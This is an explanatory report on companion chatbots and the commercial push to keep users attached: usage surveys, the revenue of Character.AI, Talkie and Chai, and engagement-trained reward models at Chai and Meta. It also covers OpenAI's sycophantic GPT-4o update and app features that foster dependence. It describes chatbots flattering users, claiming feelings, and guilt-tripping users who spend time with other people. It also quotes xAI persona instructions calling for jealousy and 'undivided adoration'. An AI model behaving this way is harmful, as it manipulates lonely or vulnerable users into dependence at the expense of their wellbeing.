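# Companion AI and the competition for emotional attachment: dependence, human relationships, and the risks to children, families and schools

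## What companion AI is and how it is used

Companion AI is a chatbot designed or marketed for an ongoing emotional relationship, such as friendship or romance. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, are sold for many tasks, including answering questions, drafting letters and writing code. Both run on the same underlying technology, and people use both for companionship.

What a person types to a chatbot can show whether they want information or company. A teenager who asks ChatGPT why the Roman Republic collapsed wants an answer that would serve anyone who asked. In 2024 a girl filmed herself asking ChatGPT, "What's something you know about me that no one else does?" The reply was affectionate, and 2.3 million people watched the video, according to *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), an essay from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge.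 The answer to her question would be of no use to anyone else, because the question assumes a shared history and is a request to feel known.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes companions from assistants by three features. Companions give empathetic replies where an assistant would stay neutral, they have no specific task to complete, and their makers explicitly design them to support a long-term bond. This distinction works well enough for classifying products but poorly for classifying users, because most people who turn to a chatbot for company use one that was not marketed as a companion.

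The best figures on how many people use AI for companionship come from a survey of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). A third had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support at least once in the previous year, including 8% who did so every week and 4% who did so every day. Among those users, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% a product made for companionship. A smaller British survey of 750 people, described in the Bennett School essay, found that nearly one in twenty relied on AI for emotional support. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, since the first includes people who used AI this way only once in the year, while the second counts only those who relied on it.

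So the same ChatGPT account can hold a history essay and, a few lines further down the list of chats, a long account of a breakup. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said that young people especially use it as "a therapist, a life coach". The assistants have also moved towards the companions in manner. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning replies that build a bond, for example by claiming feelings or showing personal investment in the user. Scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. (Another language model did the scoring, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact size.)

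How close users feel to a chatbot varies by product. In research that De Freitas reviews, users of the companion app Replika rated it as closer to them than any human relationship except a family member, while ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT as less close than every human relationship on the list, including strangers.

### Personas and memory

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A persona is mostly a piece of text that steers this prediction. Before the user's first message, the software inserts a description of a character's name, history, temperament and way of speaking, perhaps with some sample dialogue. If the description introduces Mara, a dry-humoured lighthouse keeper who gets few visitors and is always glad of one, the most likely next words are those such a person would use, and the model produces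 them. The same model will produce the speech of a Spanish teacher if the description is of a Spanish teacher.

Business of Apps' *character.ai Revenue and Usage Statistics (2024)* (2024) put the number of personas on Character.AI at 18 million, including trip planners, language teachers, Albert Einstein and interactive detective stories. Users write characters themselves on both Character.AI and its competitor Chai.

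Developers can also alter the model itself, so that its warmth no longer depends on the description. They usually do this by training it further on examples of the conversation they want. For their trial, Kirk and colleagues instead added a numerical adjustment to the internal workings of an openly available model, which let them raise or lower its friendliness by degrees.

The model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the software around it has to supply the memory. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the character description and the conversation so far, and the model processes all of it again. The company keeps the transcript after the session ends, and the software can include some of it in the next session. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the software often supplies a summary or a few stored facts instead, such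 as that the user has a sister called Ana or a job interview on Thursday. If the chatbot asks on Friday how the interview went, it does so because the software added a line about it to the prompt, but the user has the experience of a friend remembering.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, uses this continuity to distinguish companions from assistants. An assistant's session ends once it has answered the question, while a companion keeps the same character and continues the relationship across sessions. Assistants now store facts about their users too, which is why the girl's question to ChatGPT made sense, so memory no longer clearly separates the two. It is also unclear how much memory adds to a chatbot's appeal. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to past chats made no measurable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the chatbot.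 But they chatted for only five to ten minutes a day on assigned topics, so the result may not apply to a character that someone has shaped for a year.

### The main products and how they earn money

User counts for these products are hard to compare because companies count different things. Some report everyone who ever signed up, while others report only people active in a given month or day.

Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, is the best-documented service because its bankruptcy produced a sworn account of the business. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave that account to the court on 13 October 2026, the day after the company filed for protection. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Adams put the service at about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. *Meta's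 Distribution Advantage Over Character.AI*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, gives 20 million monthly users and about 75 minutes a day for July 2025. The audience seems to have shrunk by two fifths while the time per user rose by more than half, perhaps because casual users left and heavy users stayed. But from October 2025 the company also restricted, and eventually ended, open-ended chat for under-18s, and Rijo points out that the filing does not make clear whether the new figures date from before or after that change.

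The filing also shows that Character.AI earns little from each user. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, which it had introduced only in mid-2025. That comes to about 44 cents per monthly user. Its $9.99 monthly subscription gave users faster replies, priority at busy times and voice calls with characters, according to Sacra. The company had an operating loss of $8–9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of its costs.

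Character.ai attributed its bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that its legal problems included lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service.

The service looks likely to survive. On 2 December 2026 Character.AI announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories would pass to the new owner so that they can continue where they stopped, but accounts belonging to under-18s would not. Before the auction, 42 state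 attorneys general had moved to block a sale over the privacy of children's data (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The company objects to the description of the deal as a sale of user data to a data buyer. Still, whoever owns the platform owns the stored chats, which allow characters to resume old conversations.

Talkie, which goes by the name Xingye in China, belongs to the Chinese AI company MiniMax. In the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, MiniMax reported an average of 20.05 million monthly users for January to September 2025. This is a count of devices and accounts that did at least one thing in a month, so a person with two phones may appear twice. Revenue over those nine months was $18.75 million:

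- advertising, $11.19 million
- subscriptions, $6.60 million
- in-app top-ups, $0.96 million (credits that users buy in advance and spend on virtual items)

About 1.39 million Talkie users paid at least once. Averaged over all monthly users, Talkie earned roughly ten cents per user per month, less than a quarter of Character.AI's later figure. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from all the company's consumer products doubled to $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, but that total includes a popular video generator, so it does not show how much Talkie earned.

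Chai, a small company in Palo Alto, runs an app where people build their own characters. In a 2025 funding announcement, it reported 2 million daily users, sessions averaging 90 minutes and annual revenue of $40 million. By 2026, it was reporting annual revenue of $70 million. If both companies' figures are right, Chai now earns slightly more than Character.AI was earning in August 2026.

Replika gives each user a single companion and sells subscriptions and in-app extras, such as clothes for the companion. De Freitas lists 2.5 million users for Replika and over 660 million for XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that began at Microsoft in 2014. Neither figure is dated, and the XiaoIce figure almost certainly counts everyone who has ever talked to the chatbot, so it is not comparable with the monthly figures for the other apps.

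Large social media companies have built AI characters into services that people already use. Meta added 28 to Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp in September 2023, according to Sacra, and Snapchat has a chatbot called My AI. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* linked Mark Zuckerberg's growing emphasis on personalised chatbots at Meta to the long hours people were spending on Character.AI. Users do not need to install a new app to talk to these characters, but the size of Instagram's audience does not show how many people do.

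ChatGPT reached a billion monthly app users by June 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). It reached a billion weekly users by October, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. If one in twenty of those people used it for comfort, that would be 50 million, more than the monthly users of Character.AI and Talkie combined.

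### Why people value them

Some people use these apps for fiction. MiniMax describes Talkie as an entertainment platform, and a detective story on Character.AI need not involve a relationship with the detective. The twenty million monthly users therefore include some who have not formed a friendship with a character.

People who come for company often describe it as a comfort. One woman quoted in the Bennett School essay said ChatGPT had made her less anxious about dating, health and her career. Experiments partly support such accounts. In work that De Freitas reviews, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard. Others use AI to practise social interactions, as 18% of American teenagers in one 2025 survey had done. A shy person can rehearse asking for a date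 or starting an argument with a flatmate. Many people also value talking to something that will not think less of them or tell a mutual friend what they said.

The other support available to a user also matters. At three in the morning there may be nobody else awake, and professional help can be slow to arrive. The Bennett School essay cites an analysis of National Health Service data in which 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment.

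### Attachment, dependence and substitution

Feeling attached to a chatbot, depending on it, and replacing other people with it are different things, though people often confuse them when arguing about companion AI. One may be true of a person when another is not, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

In psychology, attachment is a bond with a particular figure whom a person seeks out for comfort and security and misses when they are apart. A widower who talks to his Replika every evening and would grieve if the company closed it is attached, even if he sees his friends as often as he ever did and can go on holiday for a week without opening the app. De Freitas argues that such attachment can do people good, and that the aim should be to prevent its harmful forms. Treating attachment itself as the harm would lead to recommending colder chatbots for everyone, including users like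 this widower.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for comfort or to manage one's feelings, and either finding it hard to cut back or continuing without benefit. A person can be dependent without feeling affection for the chatbot. A student may feel nothing for ChatGPT, for example, but be unable to calm down after a quarrel until she has typed out what happened. To tell whether she is dependent, a researcher would need to know more than her hours of use, such as what happens when she tries to stop or whether she keeps returning after ChatGPT has stopped helping.

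Substitution is the replacement of time, disclosure or care that would otherwise have gone to other people. A man who spends Friday night with a chatbot has given up human company if he would otherwise have gone out, but not if he would have watched television. Measuring substitution requires a comparison with similar people who had no chatbot. De Freitas notes that the two strongest studies so far, a four-week randomised trial and a panel followed for twelve months, both lacked a comparison group without AI. In the Bennett School survey, one person in fifty reported having chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person. This is a form of substitution, but one such choice is weak evidence that a person's friendships have declined.

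The figure of two hours a day on Character.AI does not show whether users meet all three conditions or none, because a user could spend that time confiding in a character they would mourn or working on a detective story.

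## How companies compete for returning users and train chatbots to keep them

By August 2026, Character.AI was taking in 44 cents per monthly user. At that rate, someone who tries a companion app once and leaves is worth almost nothing to its owner, so companies track retention, the share of users who come back after a given period. Retention takes weeks to measure, but the software has to choose each reply within seconds. To train a chatbot for retention, a company needs something it can measure soon after each reply that correlates with users coming back.

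### Chai's reward model

Chai published an unusually full description of its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Its chatbot then ran on GPT-J, a model that was small even at the time. Chai used its users' behaviour to label the chatbot's replies, because paying people to judge them is slow and expensive. It gave a reply a 1 if the user kept writing afterwards and a 0 if the user stopped. Other versions gave a 0 to any reply the user had asked the app to regenerate, or used the star ratings that the app occasionally requested. The full dataset held 50 million partial conversations.

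With these labels they trained a reward model, a second and smaller program that scores possible replies. Write x for the conversation so far and y for a candidate reply. The score is an estimated probability:

r(x, y) = P(the user keeps writing | x, y)

For each message, the chatbot produced N candidate replies, normally four, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score:

chosen reply = argmax r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

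Suppose that N is 3 and a user has just typed that her boss shouted at her. The replies and scores here are invented.

| Candidate reply | r(x, y) |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry. I hope tomorrow is better." | 0.48 |
| "I've been thinking about you all day. What did he say this time?" | 0.81 |
| "That sounds horrible. Could you ring your sister tonight?" | 0.37 |

The app sends the second reply, which says it missed her, although nobody programmed it to say that. If similar replies had tended to come before longer conversations, the reward model would score them highly for that reason alone. The third reply may be the best one for her, but it scores lower because a person who calls her sister stops chatting with the app.

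Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests of the system, which compare how randomly assigned users behave with different versions of a product. Using groups of 10,000 new daily users, they reported conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher than with the same chatbot and no reward model. The 70% is their headline figure, but the largest gain in their detailed tables is about 51%. The retention increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the reward model would raise that to about 13.

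One of their experiments compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that produced the longest conversations did the least for retention. Satisfying replies seem to have brought people back more than long conversations did. The experiment shows that this kind of selection works commercially, but it did not measure whether anyone grew attached to a character, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from attachment.

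A tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold larger reward model added about 5. An app with many users can therefore build a better reward model than a newcomer can, which helps it keep those users.

### Later practice at Meta

Chai's system filtered the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot. Meta has since used such scores to train the model itself. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and say they optimised it for engagement.

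Meta trained its main reward model on the choices of trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Other models, trained on real traffic, predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and helped pick training examples. The company then adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, released it to a random share of users for a week, and used the new conversations for the next round.

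They tracked "breadth", roughly how many users engaged in a given period, and "depth", how much those users engaged. Of the eight versions they released between July 2024 and April 2025, seven beat the previous version. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that lectured the user fell.

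Version 12 was the exception. On user traffic, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's about 71% of the time, well above the usual range, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that the reward model rated more highly than people did, including replies with many more emoji. Nie and colleagues therefore suggested, as a rule of thumb, keeping the preference rate below 65%. This protects engagement figures from errors in the reward model, but it doesn't help users who ought to log off when the model correctly predicts what will engage them. Meta did run safety checks on each version, but the response measures that Nie and colleagues list, which range from emoji use to needless refusals, don't cover loneliness or dependence.

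Another Meta team trained its general assistant on users' approval instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, but those who gave more on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. In a live A/B test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

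The model also said goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so farewells scored well. The love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Some companion apps do the opposite and use farewell tactics to delay a user's departure. Training a model hard for either approval or time spent can therefore make it do worse on the other.

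### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. This was an example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains each update with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, but people also reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

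Training can favor flattery even if no one wants it to, as an invented example shows. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 90% of the weight and the ratings carry the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64.

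OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the update based on the users' response. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. After seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI changed its standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

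Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their account is much the same, but it adds details that make what happened look less like an oversight. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test had also been more likely to return each day to the new version, known internally as HH. By then, the daily and weekly return rate had become an important measure at the company.

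The two accounts differ on how much warning OpenAI had. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the company would still have had more warning than its account suggests.

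OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG, a March version that it described as more balanced. GG was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had publicly criticised as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), quotes a person who worked on the model as saying that training on user signals had given engagement a "'wow' bump". The full text, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on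 their choices. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

Critics blamed the measurement itself. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, argues that any system built on A/B tests and thumbs ratings will push towards sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points to research in which well-written flattery beat the correct answer a noticeable share of the time. OpenAI's first proposed remedy, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people tire of within a week, but it is less clearly a remedy for attachment, since an attached user may well be satisfied for months.

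### Code Orange and the target for daily users

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it called "less effusively agreeable". Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a code orange that spring to fix sycophancy, according to Low's reprint.

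Altman then declared a "code red" in December, pausing side projects for eight weeks so that staff could improve ChatGPT. In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap called such alerts an ordinary way of "forcing company focus", according to Fortune's *What OpenAI's code red will accomplish* (2025). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable.

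A target for daily users does not prove that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to create attachment, since faster replies or better images could also raise the number. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Chai's results give some support to Wong's explanation, since the reward model meant to avoid unsatisfactory replies raised retention more than the one meant to prolong conversations.

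Counts of return visits don't distinguish between people whom OpenAI would presumably want to tell apart. An accountant who opens ChatGPT every morning to check a spreadsheet counts as one daily user, and so does someone who cannot get to sleep without telling it about her day. If an update helps the accountant and makes the other user more reliant, both effects raise the figure.

### Attachment as an aim and as a side effect

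The evidence of intent is much stronger at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot Grok. The reporters also obtained the instructions for Ani, an anime-style companion that xAI released in 2025, which told the model to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". Instructions for another character called for a "magnetic, unforgettable connection" and suggested asking a fun question if the conversation stalled. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

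In this case, someone explicitly wrote down attachment as the goal. OpenAI's thumbs ratings rewarded replies that people approved of, including ones that admired them, but attachment was not a stated goal. Meta's character training falls somewhere between the two, because it aimed at engagement and would have favoured attachment wherever attached users wrote more.

Users may not be able to tell the difference, but the two problems require different fixes. xAI could remove Ani's jealousy by deleting a few lines, while OpenAI had to work out which training signals had gone wrong and build tests for a fault its existing tests had missed.

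A company also finds it harder to deny intent once it knows about the side effect. In 2020, when Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, OpenAI staff were already arguing about emotional dependence. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Safety researchers later suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed for months, partly because some colleagues thought the study behind it was too small.

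Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that OpenAI leaves harmful features in the adult product because they are profitable. He points out that the version for teenagers is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. This shows that OpenAI can restrict such behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that profit is the motive, because many adults ask for warmth and protested in August 2025 when they got less of it.

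### A choice between two firms

A company that would rather not train its chatbot to foster attachment may lose profits to rivals that do. The example below uses invented annual profits, in millions of dollars, for two firms that sell similar chatbots.

| | B holds back | B trains for attachment |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A 35, B 65 |
| **A trains for attachment** | A 65, B 35 | A 45, B 45 |

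If B doesn't train for attachment, A earns 65 by training for it and 50 by not doing so. If B does train for attachment, A earns 45 by doing the same and 35 by not doing so. A therefore earns more by training for attachment whatever B does, and the same is true for B. When both do it, they earn 45 each instead of 50, because they pay for longer conversations that win neither of them any customers.

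The argument depends on the numbers. Suppose that training for attachment also costs a firm something in cancellations, reputation, lawsuits or lost business customers. If that cost is above 15, holding back pays whatever the rival does. If it is below 10, attachment still pays whatever the rival does. (In between, it pays only against a rival that holds back.)

How much companies stand to gain from users' attachment is also uncertain. The gains at Chai and Meta were measured by comparing versions of the same company's product, so they do not show how many users a company would take from a competitor. The gains also came from training for engagement in general, and nobody has measured how much attachment contributed.

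### How strong the opposing pressures are

Users can complain or cancel, but they do not all want the same thing. In April 2025 some complained that ChatGPT flattered them, and in August some complained that it had stopped. The August complaints probably influenced OpenAI more because some of those users were grieving for a particular model. Companies will find it harder to make a chatbot less warm once they have let users become attached to it.

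Bad publicity has not reliably driven users away either. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January 2026 than in the same days of December, during a scandal over sexualised images it had made of real women and apparent children. Big Technology put Grok's market share at 15.2% in January, up from 12.0% a month earlier. The images were drawing attention to the app, so this growth is poor evidence that Ani, its companion character, attracted people.

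Lawsuits are a more serious threat. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, and Character.AI named legal problems among the causes of its bankruptcy. But a suit generally needs an identifiable injury, so a man who talks to a chatbot for four hours every evening and has let his friendships lapse would struggle to bring one. Liability therefore gives companies a strong reason to prevent suicides and psychotic episodes, but probably a much weaker one to prevent ordinary dependence.

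The strongest counterweight to the competition for users' attachment may be that AI for work earns more than AI for companionship. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), which describes Anthropic's coding tool as a leading product among developers. Calcalist reports that Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's products, told staff to treat Anthropic's progress as a wake-up call and to win back developers and business customers. A firm that pays for working code gains nothing from a chatbot designed to prolong conversation. Consumer popularity can bring in little revenue. Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX* reports that Grok has 117 million users but only about 1.9 million subscribers to its premium tiers, or fewer than one in sixty.

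This pressure has the most effect on companies that can sell to businesses. Chai and Replika have no coding tool to sell them. Even OpenAI, which does sell to businesses, has hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT without paying, so it turned to advertising.

### Advertising, personality settings and adult modes

In October 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" and said it tends to "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). By January 2026 OpenAI was bringing ads to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes a trial in the Free tier and the low-cost Go tier, with the revenue helping to cover computing costs. Free users can turn ads off if they accept a smaller daily allowance.

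Advertisers pay per view or click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, so more use can mean more income. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called this the hardest of its advertising pledges to keep. OpenAI could keep the promise and still set a target for daily users, because a person can open the app every day and spend less time in it.

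Companionship may bring in less advertising money than other uses, though. OpenAI's system matches ads to the subject of the conversation, and it is easier to sell to someone choosing a tent than to someone describing a divorce. OpenAI's *Ad policies* class loneliness, grief and relationship distress as forms of personal vulnerability, and restrict or disallow ads in areas such as dating. Those rules limit how advertisers can use a lonely user's conversation, but OpenAI could still gain from her habit of opening the app if she later asks it about tents.

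OpenAI has also begun to let users choose how warm ChatGPT is. In October 2025 Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and it later offered personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This setting is easier to defend than a hidden change in training because the user has asked for the warmth. But it gives less protection to users who are already dependent, since they are likely to choose the friendliest option.

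Erotic conversation for adults was supposed to follow soon afterwards, but in September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed it repeatedly and no longer had a launch date. OpenAI had made the feature conditional on being able to verify ages and keep minors out. Whatever its reasons for the delay, OpenAI held back for most of a year on a feature that xAI was already selling, which is more restraint than the two-firm illustration would predict.

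## Product features that build bonds and discourage leaving

Companion apps surround the conversation with features that encourage users to grow close to a character and come back to it. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed inventory of these features in *Playing Games with My Heart*. In November 2025 they opened new accounts on five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi), followed a script in each, bought a subscription and recorded what they saw.

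A walk-through can show that a feature exists, but not how it affects people. To learn its effects, we need experiments, which have been done for only some of the features, and users' own accounts. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories.

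### Personas and claims of feeling

New users of Replika and Nomi start by creating their companion. Replika gives them a long survey about their wishes and mental health, then shows an animated figure in a room they can decorate. Customising a companion may give people a sense of ownership. One user quoted in *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) said that customising an AI had "made our bond and understanding stronger", and others said they used it more. But people who already like an AI are probably also more willing to spend time customising it.

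Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 162 American adults to a chatbot with no picture, a ready-made picture or one they generated themselves. After a ten-minute chat, people who had generated their own picture reported more rapport. The effect was small; the type of picture accounted for about 4% of the variation. Some of the chatbots also copied the user's writing style without saying so, which made people less satisfied, perhaps because the character's manner kept shifting.

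Once the chat begins, the character usually claims to have feelings. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of humanlike presentation, 61 of which implied inner states such as emotions or hunger. Very soon after the first messages, characters claimed a connection with the user. Replika also has a diary of what the companion supposedly did and thought while the user was away.

These claims invite the user to look after the character. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who was in a relationship with ChatGPT, told it he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to its supposed fears. Another participant told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she meant it. De Freitas argues that companions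 engage people's caregiving instincts as well as their need for attachment.

Some evidence links such talk to longer use. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue substantially longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. The cause could run either way, since people who already intend to have a long conversation may also be more likely to express love to a chatbot. The month-long randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that relationship-seeking replies affect attachment.

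### Memory and validation

When a chatbot brings up a detail from an earlier chat, users often take it as a sign of care. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion would suddenly mention small things she had told it days before, which made her feel it had really remembered.

A chatbot's memory can also be unwelcome. Users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described details resurfacing when they did not want them to. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a companion who would remember with one that introduced itself as a stranger who would forget. People felt more comfortable with the stranger when the first conversation was about loneliness. When it was about hobbies, they felt no more comfortable with the stranger and enjoyed the companion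 more. An app that wants users to confide in it may therefore do better to start with a lighter topic, such as films.

Users may credit a chatbot's memory with a closeness that comes mostly from talking to it every day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some got a chatbot with summaries of their earlier chats, some got one with details from a survey they had filled in, and the rest got one with no information about them. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated conversation than on either kind of personalisation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, but it did not make them like it more.

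Validation is easier to provide, because it requires no information about the user beyond their last message. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. Another kept returning because she could rely on her companion to say she was right and her boyfriend was wrong.

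Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot messages they studied. They had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so the figure does not show that flattery caused the harm. OpenAI's test of its sycophantic April 2025 update is stronger evidence that flattery brings people back. Users returned to the updated version at a higher rate, though it also differed from the old one in other ways.

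### Unprompted messages, levels and payments

Companion apps also message users first. Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for turning notifications on.

Notifications written in the character's voice can feel like messages from a friend or partner. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants went to visit her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent a notification asking why she was "with a person and not me right now".

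It is unclear how well unprompted messages bring users back. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a companion whose users answered 96 of its 428 unprompted messages (22%) within an hour, compared with 73% of its ordinary replies. The gap is unsurprising, because someone who has just sent a message already has the app open. To judge whether unprompted messages bring people back, a company would need to know in how many of those 96 cases the user would have written anyway.

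Linky, Paradot and Replika turn the relationship into a game. Users reach higher levels by doing certain things in the app, which unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. All three apps also give users currency the first time they open the app each day.

Payment can become part of the relationship. Replika shows the companion's figure behind its subscription offers, and the companion responds warmly when the user buys it something. Paradot told a tester that it was creating memories, but when the tester clicked to see them, the app showed an offer to upgrade.

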